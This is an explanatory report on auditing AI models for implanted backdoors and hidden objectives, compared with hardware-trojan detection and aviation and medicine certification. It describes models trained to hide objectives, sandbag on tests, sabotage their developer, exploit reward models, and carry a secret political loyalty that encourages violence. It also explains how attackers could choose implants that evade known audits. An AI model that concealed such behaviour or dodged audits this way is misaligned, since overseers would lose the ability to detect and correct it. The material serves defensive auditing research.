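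The comparison is harder to interpret if the attacker implanted the backdoor by fine-tuning, because the changes that produce it may be spread among thousands of legitimate ones. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), Goel, Kim and colleagues trained models to describe in plain language how fine-tuning had changed them. In small demonstrations, the models accurately reported hidden behaviours. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) similarly supports comparing activations. An attacker could respond by hiding the backdoor in a broad fine-tune that also teaches the model many useful things.

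### When no clean copy exists

If the backdoor was implanted during the original training, there is no clean copy of the finished model. For example, Hu and colleagues' models picked up the backdoor in pretraining. If a developer released one of them, comparing a downloaded copy with the official release would show no difference, because both would have the backdoor.

Earlier checkpoints from the same training run are of limited help. If the poisoned text was spread throughout the data, even an early checkpoint may have learned from it. Pretraining also changes nearly every weight between one checkpoint and the next, so the poison's changes would not stand out the way seven altered neurons do.

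The developer could train a second model without the poison for comparison, but would need to know which text to leave out and pay for another training run. If the second run started from different random numbers, its weights would not correspond one to one with those of the first, so subtracting one set from the other would reveal nothing. The developer could still compare how the two models behave, but that again requires inputs that contain the trigger. Chip inspectors have a similar problem when they lack a "golden" chip, a sample known to be genuine.

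An insider can create the same situation by altering the weights before the developer saves the reference copy. Every later comparison would then show no change in the tampered model. An auditor therefore has to find out when the developer saved the reference copy and who could have altered the weights before then, and the weights do not contain that information.

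## What do auditors find in models with known implants?

Auditors often find a hidden behaviour that shows up in many kinds of conversation, but they mostly miss one that depends on narrow conditions. The evidence comes from blind audits, in which one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and a second team, not told what it is, tries to find it with an agreed level of access. The first team can then check the second team's answers, which nobody can do for a real release.

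### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an auditing game that later exercises have copied. Their model exploited flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. It had learned about 50 supposed quirks of these programs, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and for needless decimal places, and it catered to them while hiding its reasons. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its objective.

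Lamerton and Roger note in their account of the game that asking the model about its objective never worked. The model revealed more when it had to write as someone other than the assistant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that it revealed information about the quirks in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of itself. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 user messages, or 25 third-person descriptions, for a 95% chance of at least one leak.

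The replication gave a Llama model with 70 billion weights the same objective. Both techniques failed almost completely once the model had been trained to conceal it. Automated questioning also failed, even when the questioner was told what the objective was. The team found a trace inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. One feature became active whenever the model catered to a quirk. But it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the team could not say whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know the objective to find it.

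Anthropic later had AI agents play the original game, as reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings won 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were key to winning. In the original game, these two kinds of access overlapped because the researchers had trained the sparse autoencoder they used to read the model's internals on the same documents that taught the model its quirks. An outside auditor with only the weights could not have built that autoencoder.

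The objective was also easier to find than a backdoor because it had no trigger. Anyone who asked the model for enough recipes would have seen it add chocolate to them.

### A loyalty with narrow conditions

Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty, from May 2026, is much closer to what an insider might implant. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views and wanted to act on them. When these conditions held, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user was not extreme, and at most 1% when the user supported a different politician. In ordinary chats, the trained models gave words almost the same probabilities as the original models did.

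The auditors used five black-box techniques. They questioned the model directly, wrote the opening of its answer for it, wrote the opening of a supposedly private scratchpad, removed the chat format so that it simply continued a text, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 outputs per model at each of five levels of knowledge. The totals for the three models are:

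| What the auditor knew | Outputs that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| The conditions, but not the politician | 0 of 450 |
| The politician, but not the conditions | 21 of 450 (4.7%) |
| Both | 52 of 450 (11.6%) |

The 17% success rate mentioned earlier was 5 outputs out of 30. Lamerton and Roger also tested a cruder model whose loyalty extended to other politicians in 19% of the relevant conversations. The auditors still found nothing in it at the first three levels.

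Knowing the name helps because the auditor can then compare politicians. When Lamerton and Roger gave auditors of the 7-billion-weight model both the name and the conditions, 18% of outputs revealed the loyalty. When they substituted four other politicians, the figure was 4% to 8%. An auditor without the name could in principle repeat this comparison for every candidate. But testing 2,000 possible beneficiaries under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 4 million conversations, not counting any comparison with a clean model.

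### Automated audits with Petri

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a free auditing tool that runs on three language models. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) explain in *Audit tools of the trade* that an auditor model invents a situation and plays every part in it, including the user and any software. The target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Petri*, reports that the tool, starting from 111 short instructions, drew deception and other misbehaviour out of 14 leading models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests harder for models to recognise.

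Petri ran 20 audits of each Qwen model at each level of auditor knowledge. The scores stayed close to those of the original models until the auditor knew both the politician and the conditions. With full knowledge, the auditor found the loyalty in 8 to 10 of the 20 audits, depending on the model. But the smallest original model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 audits because extreme prompts easily led it. An auditor who saw only that model's transcripts could have wrongly concluded that it had an implanted loyalty.

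A low Petri score may also depend more on the set-up than on the model. Slater and colleagues used Petri to look for cheating on impossible programming tasks, which it scored from 1 to 10. For one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related test. A summary of that test, without the records, produced most of the increase. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

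### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the training data. They mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations and trained a model on each mixture. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the relevant conversations, and the black-box techniques did even worse than before. The researchers then drew 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5, without telling it about the politician or the loyalty.

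| Share of data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Precision fell because the number of poisoned conversations in each sample dropped from about 12 to about 3, while the monitor raised two false alarms every time. It seems to have caught between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations in each sample, so the lower precision doesn't mean it got worse at recognising them, though these counts are too small to be sure. At similar rates, a million conversations that included 1,000 poisoned ones would produce about 400 correct flags and 20,000 false ones. Reviewers could manage that only if they could sort the flags, for example by noticing that many mention the same politician.

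The poisoned conversations were also easy for the monitor to spot because they openly encouraged violence. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could write training data that looks harmless. However, subtle behaviour may need more data, which would give a monitor more chances to find a poisoned example. Installing a fixed reply to a fixed phrase took fewer than 900 training examples, whereas installing the loyalty took about 60,000.

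*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes AI auditors that look for suspicious content in a customer's fine-tuning data and then question the resulting model about it. They caught about half of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. If 1 in 100 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, a clean result would lower the chance that a job was malicious to about 1 in 200. The paper warns that the auditors may miss triggers based on meaning, like those Lamerton and Roger used.

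Their study has other limits. The models were small by current standards, the loyalty came from fine-tuning alone, and nobody tried white-box tools such as probes. With 30 outputs per technique, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 10%. The loyalty was also unreliable in Petri's invented conversations, even when the auditor knew everything, so some of the failures may reflect a fragile implant. That would not help a defender much, because an attacker wants the implant to stay dormant during audits.

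### Black-box and white-box tools compared

AuditBench allows a broader comparison, with 56 versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama model that cover 14 hidden behaviours, each installed in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, are broad, but most appear only in particular contexts, such as discussions of AI legislation. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. Before the stronger form of this training, models trained on documents describing their behaviour confessed in about 51% of replies to test questions, and those trained on example conversations did so in about 9%. Afterwards, the rates were only 1% to 2%.

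The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by today's standards. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a prepared answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
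| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without it, the same three black-box techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. White-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The agent sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and didn't notice that the model was cheating on its tests.

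One of the better results involved a real backdoor, in the model that praises work uncritically only for Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found it through ordinary chat. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. Microsoft's scanner relies on the same tendency of models to leak their training data.

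The results suggest that access to the weights adds little if the auditor cannot interpret what it finds. They don't show that black-box access is better in general, because an auditor with white-box access can also use every black-box technique, and a more capable agent might make better use of the internal evidence.

### Games that include innocent models

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has an implant. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game that included innocent models. Auditors received five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately did badly on tests) unless a password was present, so the trigger turned the hidden behaviour off. The other three were innocent, but two of them had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives.

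After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they got two right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

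Fine-tuning on a single correct example of a test question was enough to restore the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. An auditor looking for a backdoor has less information, because there may be no known test on which the model misbehaves.

Auditing worked much better in an easier game. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work with two harmless ones. None of the three had learned to hide its sabotage, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic." A human auditor with about 2,100 Petri transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours. The automated report alone exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence against the other two got lost among thousands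 of transcripts.

### Checking what a model learns easily

A newer white-box method looks for a hidden behaviour without the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model which already has a behaviour should need less training to show it openly. They fine-tune a small share p of the adjustable weights on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, then calculate:

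R = behaviour score after training a share p / behaviour score after training all of them

A high R suggests that the behaviour was already in the model. The researchers tested this on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. They could not distinguish these models from clean ones using ten prompting techniques. But when they trained 5% of the weights, each backdoored model learned the bad behaviour faster than its clean counterpart.

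The method also worked on a tendency that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, and R for this behaviour was 0.64 when the team trained 5% of the adjustable weights. R was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model.

An auditor still has to guess the payload and write examples of it, although examples of a related behaviour were enough for seven AuditBench models. Kane and colleagues chose these models partly because the models' behaviours were easy to see, and they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

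### What a game can prove

When auditors win a game, they show that people can find at least some implants of that kind, and when they lose, they show that at least one implant can escape a particular team with particular tools. Estimating a detection rate requires many more models. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught all three saboteurs, but an audit that misses 63% of such models would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from a practice game, and one team of auditors are not enough to establish a detection rate.

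A larger benchmark would not fully solve this, because its result depends on which implants the designers include. If qᵢ is the share of implants of type i and dᵢ is the rate at which auditors find that type, the benchmark reports:

average detection rate = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

If auditors find half of the implants 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the benchmark's average is 50%. But an insider who knows the audit will choose an implant of the second type, so the rate that matters is 10%. In AuditBench, the agent's success rate also varied, averaging 51.3% across the tools with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest.

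Auditors in these tests also know that they are being tested. The AuditBench agent was instructed to identify the planted behaviour, so it never had to decide whether there was one. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor may answer that a model has no hidden behaviour, but it is also instructed to commit to the most likely one even if the evidence is weak. That is a reasonable way to score guesses, but most real models are presumably clean, so auditing them this way would produce many false positives.

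The rules can also restrict the attacker. Taylor and colleagues barred the team that made the sandbagging models from training them to evade white-box detectors. An insider with access to the same detectors would not be bound by that rule.

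## What has the search for tampered computer chips shown?

Engineers have been looking for deliberately altered chips for about twenty years. They can find most alterations if they have a trustworthy design to compare the chip with, but an attacker who knows their inspection methods can still evade them. Rather than rely on inspection, the US government certified its chip manufacturers, which proved expensive and left the military with outdated factories.

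### Trojans in hardware

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. The US Department of Defense first discussed the threat publicly in 2005, according to *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues). The trojan's payload, or harmful function, might be a kill switch or a leak of secret information. Many trojans also have a trigger, which *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes as circuitry that monitors the chip's signals and activates the payload only under very rare conditions.

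As with AI models, the opportunity to tamper comes from relying on someone else's work. A factory for the most advanced chips costs so much that most companies only design their chips and pay a foundry to make them. The designer sends the foundry a layout file that shows where every component goes. Someone at the foundry, or anyone who intercepts the file, could alter it.

Chipmakers test finished chips by feeding them inputs and checking the outputs. This is unlikely to activate a trigger that depends on many signals at once. Suppose that the trigger needs k signals to have particular values, and that each signal has the right value half the time, independently of the others. The chance that a random test activates it is:

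(1/2)ᵏ

If a trigger requires particular values on 20 signals, a random test has about a one in a million chance of setting it off, and a tester would soon come across it. With 64 signals, a tester running a billion random tests per second would need 585 years on average.

Hardware attackers face a trade-off that people who tamper with models mostly avoid. Yang and colleagues point out that a more complex trigger is harder to set off by accident but needs more circuitry, which makes it easier to find by inspecting the chip. A backdoor in a language model only changes the values of existing weights, so the model doesn't get bigger.

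### What each detection method needs

Functional testing requires only the chip and a description of how it should behave, but a test must activate the trigger to reveal the tampering. A second method measures side effects of the chip's activity, such as power consumption or signal delay, and compares them with those of a genuine, or "golden", chip. Yang and colleagues say this method works well against large trojans in simple circuits, where a tester can try every input.

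The difficulty is getting a golden chip, as Becker (2013) noted in a talk on hardware trojans. If someone altered the layout file before production, every chip from the foundry will contain the trojan. A buyer could measure a few chips and then take them apart to confirm they were genuine, but that requires imaging, the third method.

To image a chip, inspectors grind and etch it down to its lowest layers, photograph these with a scanning electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the layout file. They don't need to know the trigger, but the process destroys the chip, so they can only check samples. If a foundry had altered 1 in 100 chips, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 for a 95% chance of including an altered one.

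### Changes that ordinary imaging missed

In his talk, Becker presented a trojan that left every wire and transistor in place. He and his colleagues changed only the dopants, small amounts of added material that determine how a transistor conducts electricity. They tried this on designs including Intel's random number generator. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* quotes their conclusion that such trojans resist most detection techniques, including detailed optical inspection and comparison with chips known to be untampered.

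A year later, Sugawara and colleagues made differences in dopants visible with an electron microscope. The trojan had therefore been undetectable with the usual instruments, but not in the sense of the cryptographic proofs. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, expect imaging a whole chip this way to be costly and difficult. Yang and colleagues explain that dopant changes can only modify existing circuits, which makes it hard to build a sophisticated trigger. Ordinary tests are therefore more likely to expose trojans made this way.

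*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. The detection rates therefore come from attacks that researchers built themselves, as they do for backdoors in language models.

### A trojan the size of one logic gate

Yang and colleagues designed a trojan that was hard to detect with tests and had it manufactured in a working processor. It could be as small as a single logic gate and took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. The trigger was an analog circuit that responded to a pattern of activity normal software hardly ever produces. The payload gave an ordinary program the highest level of access to the processor.

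The trojan worked on all ten chips that Yang and colleagues tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and none of five standard benchmark programs set it off. It also used too little power to be noticed. They estimated that the trigger used at most 0.5 microwatts, while their measurements of the whole processor varied by up to 3 microwatts either way.

Even a test that activated the payload might not have revealed it, because most software runs the same at any level of access. Yang and colleagues recommended monitoring the chip's behaviour while it is in use. *A2* also prompted more specific defences, such as the tamper-evident wiring proposed in *T-TER* (2019).

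Yang and colleagues doubted that imaging would help either, because their malicious gate looks almost the same as all the others. Their doubt may be too pessimistic if the inspector has a reliable layout file, which would show that the gate should not be there.

### A red team and a blue team

In 2023, Puschner and colleagues tested imaging on four generations of chip, named after their feature size in nanometres (nm). A red team made ten small changes per chip. It made them in the layout files because it couldn't alter finished chips, according to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. A blue team, which didn't know where the changes were, then looked for mismatches between the file and the chip's cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip.

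| Chip | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | Unaltered cells flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. The algorithm flagged 554 of 3.4 million cells, and only about one flag in 15 was correct. False flags are less of a problem here than in a language model, because a person can compare each flagged cell with a picture of what should be there. An auditor who finds a suspicious neuron usually has no such picture.

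All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features. It was unclear whether better images would have helped, so Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same photographs. Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the blue team had missed, but it also raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip.

They also found a more serious problem in all four chips, which used sets of standard cells where some pairs do different jobs but look almost the same. In three of the sets, at least one pair had identical patterns of electrical contacts, the feature their method compares, so sharper pictures of the same kind would not tell the two cells apart. The 28 nm set had five such pairs.

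The original red team placed its changes at random, whereas an attacker who knew how the inspection worked would swap cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues designed, but did not manufacture, two processors in which a handful of such swaps disabled the checks on what a program may access. The blue team's 93% detection rate is therefore poor evidence of how often inspection would catch such an attacker, and the AI auditing benchmarks had the same weakness.

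Chip designers can make any swap visible by avoiding cells that look the same as another cell. For the 28 nm set, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%. AI developers have no comparable list of weights to avoid.

Preventing tampering through design alone is harder. In a contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers tried to protect their layouts against three attackers, and even the highly optimised layouts had exploitable weaknesses. Dorschel and colleagues recommend starting with procedural controls, such as restricting access to design files and recording every change, and adding inspection where the stakes justify it.

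### Certifying the people who make the chips

The US government had begun with procedural controls two decades earlier. In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons and intelligence systems. DoD and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry programme the following year, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), which runs the programme, still defines trust in its *Trusted Supplier Program* as confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. Accreditation includes security clearances for staff and buildings.

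GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from the US government's audit office, reports that DoD had accredited 64 suppliers by August 2014, but only IBM could make the leading-edge chips DoD needed. IBM then transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners, which left DoD's future access to those chips uncertain. Trusted production has also been expensive. DMEA lists a $3.13 billion contract with GlobalFoundries that lets the government place orders for ten years. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) describes the programme's factories as "far behind the leading edge".

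The certificate also guaranteed less than its name suggests. The Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, led a review by 27 experts at Congress's request. Coleman (2023) explains in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* that the programme mainly keeps classified designs secret. It relies on the foundry's normal practices to keep the chips free of tampering, without checking that they do. The panel considered it reasonable to assume that cleared staff had not sabotaged production, but "impossible to prove".

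The panel also thought DoD had concentrated on the wrong stage. An attacker would find it extremely difficult to alter the manufacture of an advanced chip without anyone noticing. Design, packaging, testing and configuration were riskier, but had received much less protection.

### From trusting people to trusting data

DoD has been developing an alternative called quantifiable assurance, which uses data from each step of a chip's design and manufacture to look for signs of tampering. For example, an unexpected delay might mean somebody had time to interfere with a batch. Coleman's panel described the older approach as "based on trusting humans" and the newer one as "based on trusting data". But much of that data concerns how the foundry made the chip, so the new approach is still largely a process control.

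In 2023 it was only a prototype. A pilot project found vulnerabilities that had gone unnoticed, but the companies' reluctance to share proprietary data was a major barrier. In a project to develop chips for military GPS receivers, the design files lacked parts that belonged to other companies, which limited DoD's ability to rebuild the design and check it independently. The panel concluded that DoD needed both approaches, and that experts can judge assurance from evidence although nobody can put a number on it.

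The Department of Defense said it could not plan a transition until someone had proved the new method at least as protective as the old one. A congressional committee worried that this standard was impossible to meet, given how hard it is to prove that any security method works. Requiring similar proof before adopting controls on AI training would create the same problem.

DoD's current policy combines the two approaches. According to DMEA, custom chips for a specific military use must still come from an accredited supplier if they go into systems covered by the policy. But DoD (2023) proposed using "trusted suppliers when available, or alternative methods when needed", and DoD (2024) requires the level of assurance for a critical component to match the importance of the system it is in. The latest instruction, DoD (2025), calls for risk-based assessments and more suppliers. Coleman's panel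 found that the vast majority of DoD's chip purchases did not go through trusted suppliers.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A chip inspector knows from the layout file what every cell should be. Developers of an AI model choose the network's structure, the data and the training code, but they have no specification for what each trained weight should be. An earlier checkpoint can serve as the golden chip, but only for changes made after the developer saved it.

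The imaging studies also assume that the layout file contains no trojan. If a corrupt designer puts one in the file, the chip will match the file, and comparing the two won't reveal the trojan. An insider who tampers with a training run is much like that designer, so the successes of chip imaging are least relevant to insider attacks, the kind that worries AI companies most.

In other respects, models are much easier to inspect. Copies of a model can be identical, so an auditor can examine one and use checksums to confirm that the others match, whereas each chip may have been altered individually. Reading the weights doesn't damage them, and dust can't obscure them. The blue team needed about 146 hours to photograph roughly six square millimetres of chip, whereas a computer can read every weight in a large model within minutes.

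AI auditors already have the complete, accurate data that chip inspectors work hard to get, but struggle to interpret it. Each cell in a chip performs a known logical operation, so an engineer who finds a replaced cell can work out what the change does, whereas a single weight has no such meaning. Better microscopy eventually revealed Becker's dopant changes, but any comparable advance for AI would have to come from understanding what the weights do together.

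## How do other industries certify what inspection cannot settle?

Regulators of aircraft and medicines test the product and also certify how it is made. This approach has a good record against accidental faults, although nobody knows how much the rules contributed to it. It is much weaker against sabotage, because a saboteur can work inside the approved process.

In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) distinguishes product-based from process-based assurance. Product-based assurance relies on evidence about the product itself, such as test results or a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Process-based assurance relies on evidence about how people made it, such as the developers' qualifications or the coding rules they followed. An audit of a model's weights is product-based, while the accreditation of chip foundries is mostly process-based.

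### Aircraft software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. In its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard as one way to show that software complies with the regulations. A manufacturer that chooses this route should meet every objective for the software's level and give the FAA any supporting records it asks for.

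The level depends on the worst thing that a failure could do. Rushby gives the target failure rates, and *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the number of objectives:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | 71 |
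| B | Hazardous, with a large loss of safety margin | About 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | About 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | Can be higher | 26 |

Many of the objectives concern a chain of documents. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) describes how developers turn the requirements for an aircraft system into high-level requirements for its software, then into detailed low-level requirements, source code and an executable program. Traceability means that an engineer can follow each requirement forward to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and can follow each piece of code back to the requirement it implements.

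Traceability can help expose hidden code. At Level A, developers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests run. A branch that waits for a secret password should show up as code that traces to no requirement. At Level D the same branch could go unnoticed, because the standard does not require traceability down to source code, according to *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020). Traceability would not work for a language model, because there is no specification to trace its weights to.

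The higher levels also require more independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does the checking. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) lists ten objectives that need independent verification at Level B, including whether the source code meets the low-level requirements. Engineers approved by the FAA but employed by the manufacturers do much of the FAA's own oversight. Rushby admits that this looks like a fox guarding a henhouse, but adds that these engineers may know the system better than outsiders do and that the arrangement provides far more reviewers.

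### How correctness relates to failure rates

Rushby points out that this scheme's targets are failure rates but its objectives are all about correctness, so it is unclear why meeting more objectives should make failures rarer. Nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion directly, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave in 1993.

His answer, which builds on earlier work by Bev Littlewood and others, is that extra objectives raise the chance that the software is perfect. Perfect software never has a safety failure, however long it runs. In simplified form:

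P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and require enough random testing to show that the second factor, the chance that imperfect software fails, is below about 1 in 1,000. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, so the development process has to make the chance of imperfection as low as 1 in a billion.

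Rushby doubts that the certification process makes imperfect software as rare as aviation's reasoning requires. Judging by several incidents, he thinks recent aircraft software may fail once every 10 million hours or more often. He also thinks extensive testing of whole aircraft probably keeps the hourly chance that imperfect software fails below 1 in 1,000. The chance that certified software is imperfect may then be about 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher than required.

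The second factor doesn't help defend against a backdoor, because the attacker decides when the payload appears. Assurance therefore depends almost entirely on the first factor, the chance that somebody implanted a backdoor.

### Medicines

Makers of medicines often can't test a unit without destroying it. A company that opens a vial to check whether an injection is sterile can't then sell it, so it tests a sample. If 1 in 1,000 vials in a large batch is contaminated and the company tests 20, the chance that it finds nothing wrong is:

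0.999²⁰ ≈ 98%

A draft of *Guidance for Industry*, from the US medicines regulator, the FDA, explains that inspecting or testing a medicine, during production or afterwards, is not enough to guarantee its quality. US law therefore requires manufacturers to validate their processes. The FDA expects them to do this with designed experiments and data, preferably from the development of the process through to commercial production. The final version, *Process Validation* (2011), applies to human and animal medicines and their active ingredients.

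Sterilisation by heat shows why this can work. If D is the time that the heat takes to kill 90% of the microbes, and a vial starts with N₀ of them, the average number left after time t is:

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

Suppose a vial starts with 1,000 microbes and D, the time heat takes to kill 90% of them, is one minute. After nine minutes, an average of one microbe remains per million vials. Demonstrating that average by testing would take about three million vials, whereas a temperature record can support it for every vial in the batch. The manufacturer still has to measure D in experiments and check that the heat reached every part of the steriliser.

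### The case against relying on process

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) is a well-known criticism of process evidence for software. It found no established general correlation between following a process and getting dependable software, and warned that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

The committee explained that a factory makes many identical items, so inspecting a sample measures the quality of the process and so supports conclusions about the items nobody sampled, but software developers rarely make the same thing twice. Some certification schemes imply that following the practices for their highest level ensures less than one failure per billion hours. The National Research Council wrote that such claims "have no scientific basis".

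It also cited a 2001 study in which Andy German and Gavin Mooney compared aircraft software certified to Levels A and B under the previous version of the standard. They found no discernible difference in the remaining faults, many of which were serious. The main extra requirement at Level A was a demanding form of test coverage. In a survey of people in the industry, 59% said this coverage testing rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did.

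Defenders of the aviation standard point to its safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He partly credited thorough accident investigations, experienced companies and a slow pace of change, and concluded that nobody knew exactly how well the standard worked, or why. AI companies change their methods much faster, so they cannot count on the same advantages.

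Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The software broadly did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. This fits Rushby's observation that essentially all flight software failures come from bad requirements rather than programming errors. Holloway and Graydon explain that the standard is meant to show that software meets its requirements, and relies on a separate safety process to get those requirements right.

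The National Research Council still called a rigorous development process essential for preserving the chain of evidence. For example, a developer needs records to show that the program in use is the one reviewers analysed. Without such records, even excellent test results may be for a different product. Preserving this link is a more modest role for process evidence than certifying quality, but an audit of model weights lacks the link when nobody knows where the weights came from.

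### Common Criteria

Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, combines evidence about the product with evidence about how it was built. Accredited evaluators examine the product's design, test results and documentation, and may try to break into it. They also check how the developer controls the development environment. The top three of the standard's seven assurance levels require formal specifications.

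The National Research Council found no evidence that products evaluated up to 2007 had fewer vulnerabilities than unevaluated ones. A vendor typically hired a contractor to write the required documents after the product was finished, and could often exclude troublesome features from the evaluation. Evaluators also concentrated on security features, such as access controls, while attackers looked for mistakes anywhere in the product.

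Microsoft's experience cast particular doubt on the scheme. Windows 2000 passed an evaluation costing many millions of dollars, but its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities though it had not yet been evaluated. Microsoft credited steps in its development process, including threat modelling and tools that search source code for errors. A committee member had worked on this at Microsoft, so the example isn't independent, but it suggests that a process can improve security if its steps address the actual defects. The United States has since largely replaced the general levels with specific tests for each type of product.

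### A backdoor that the source code does not contain

Safety standards mostly assume that developers make honest mistakes. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a saboteur could get past a review of every line of source code.

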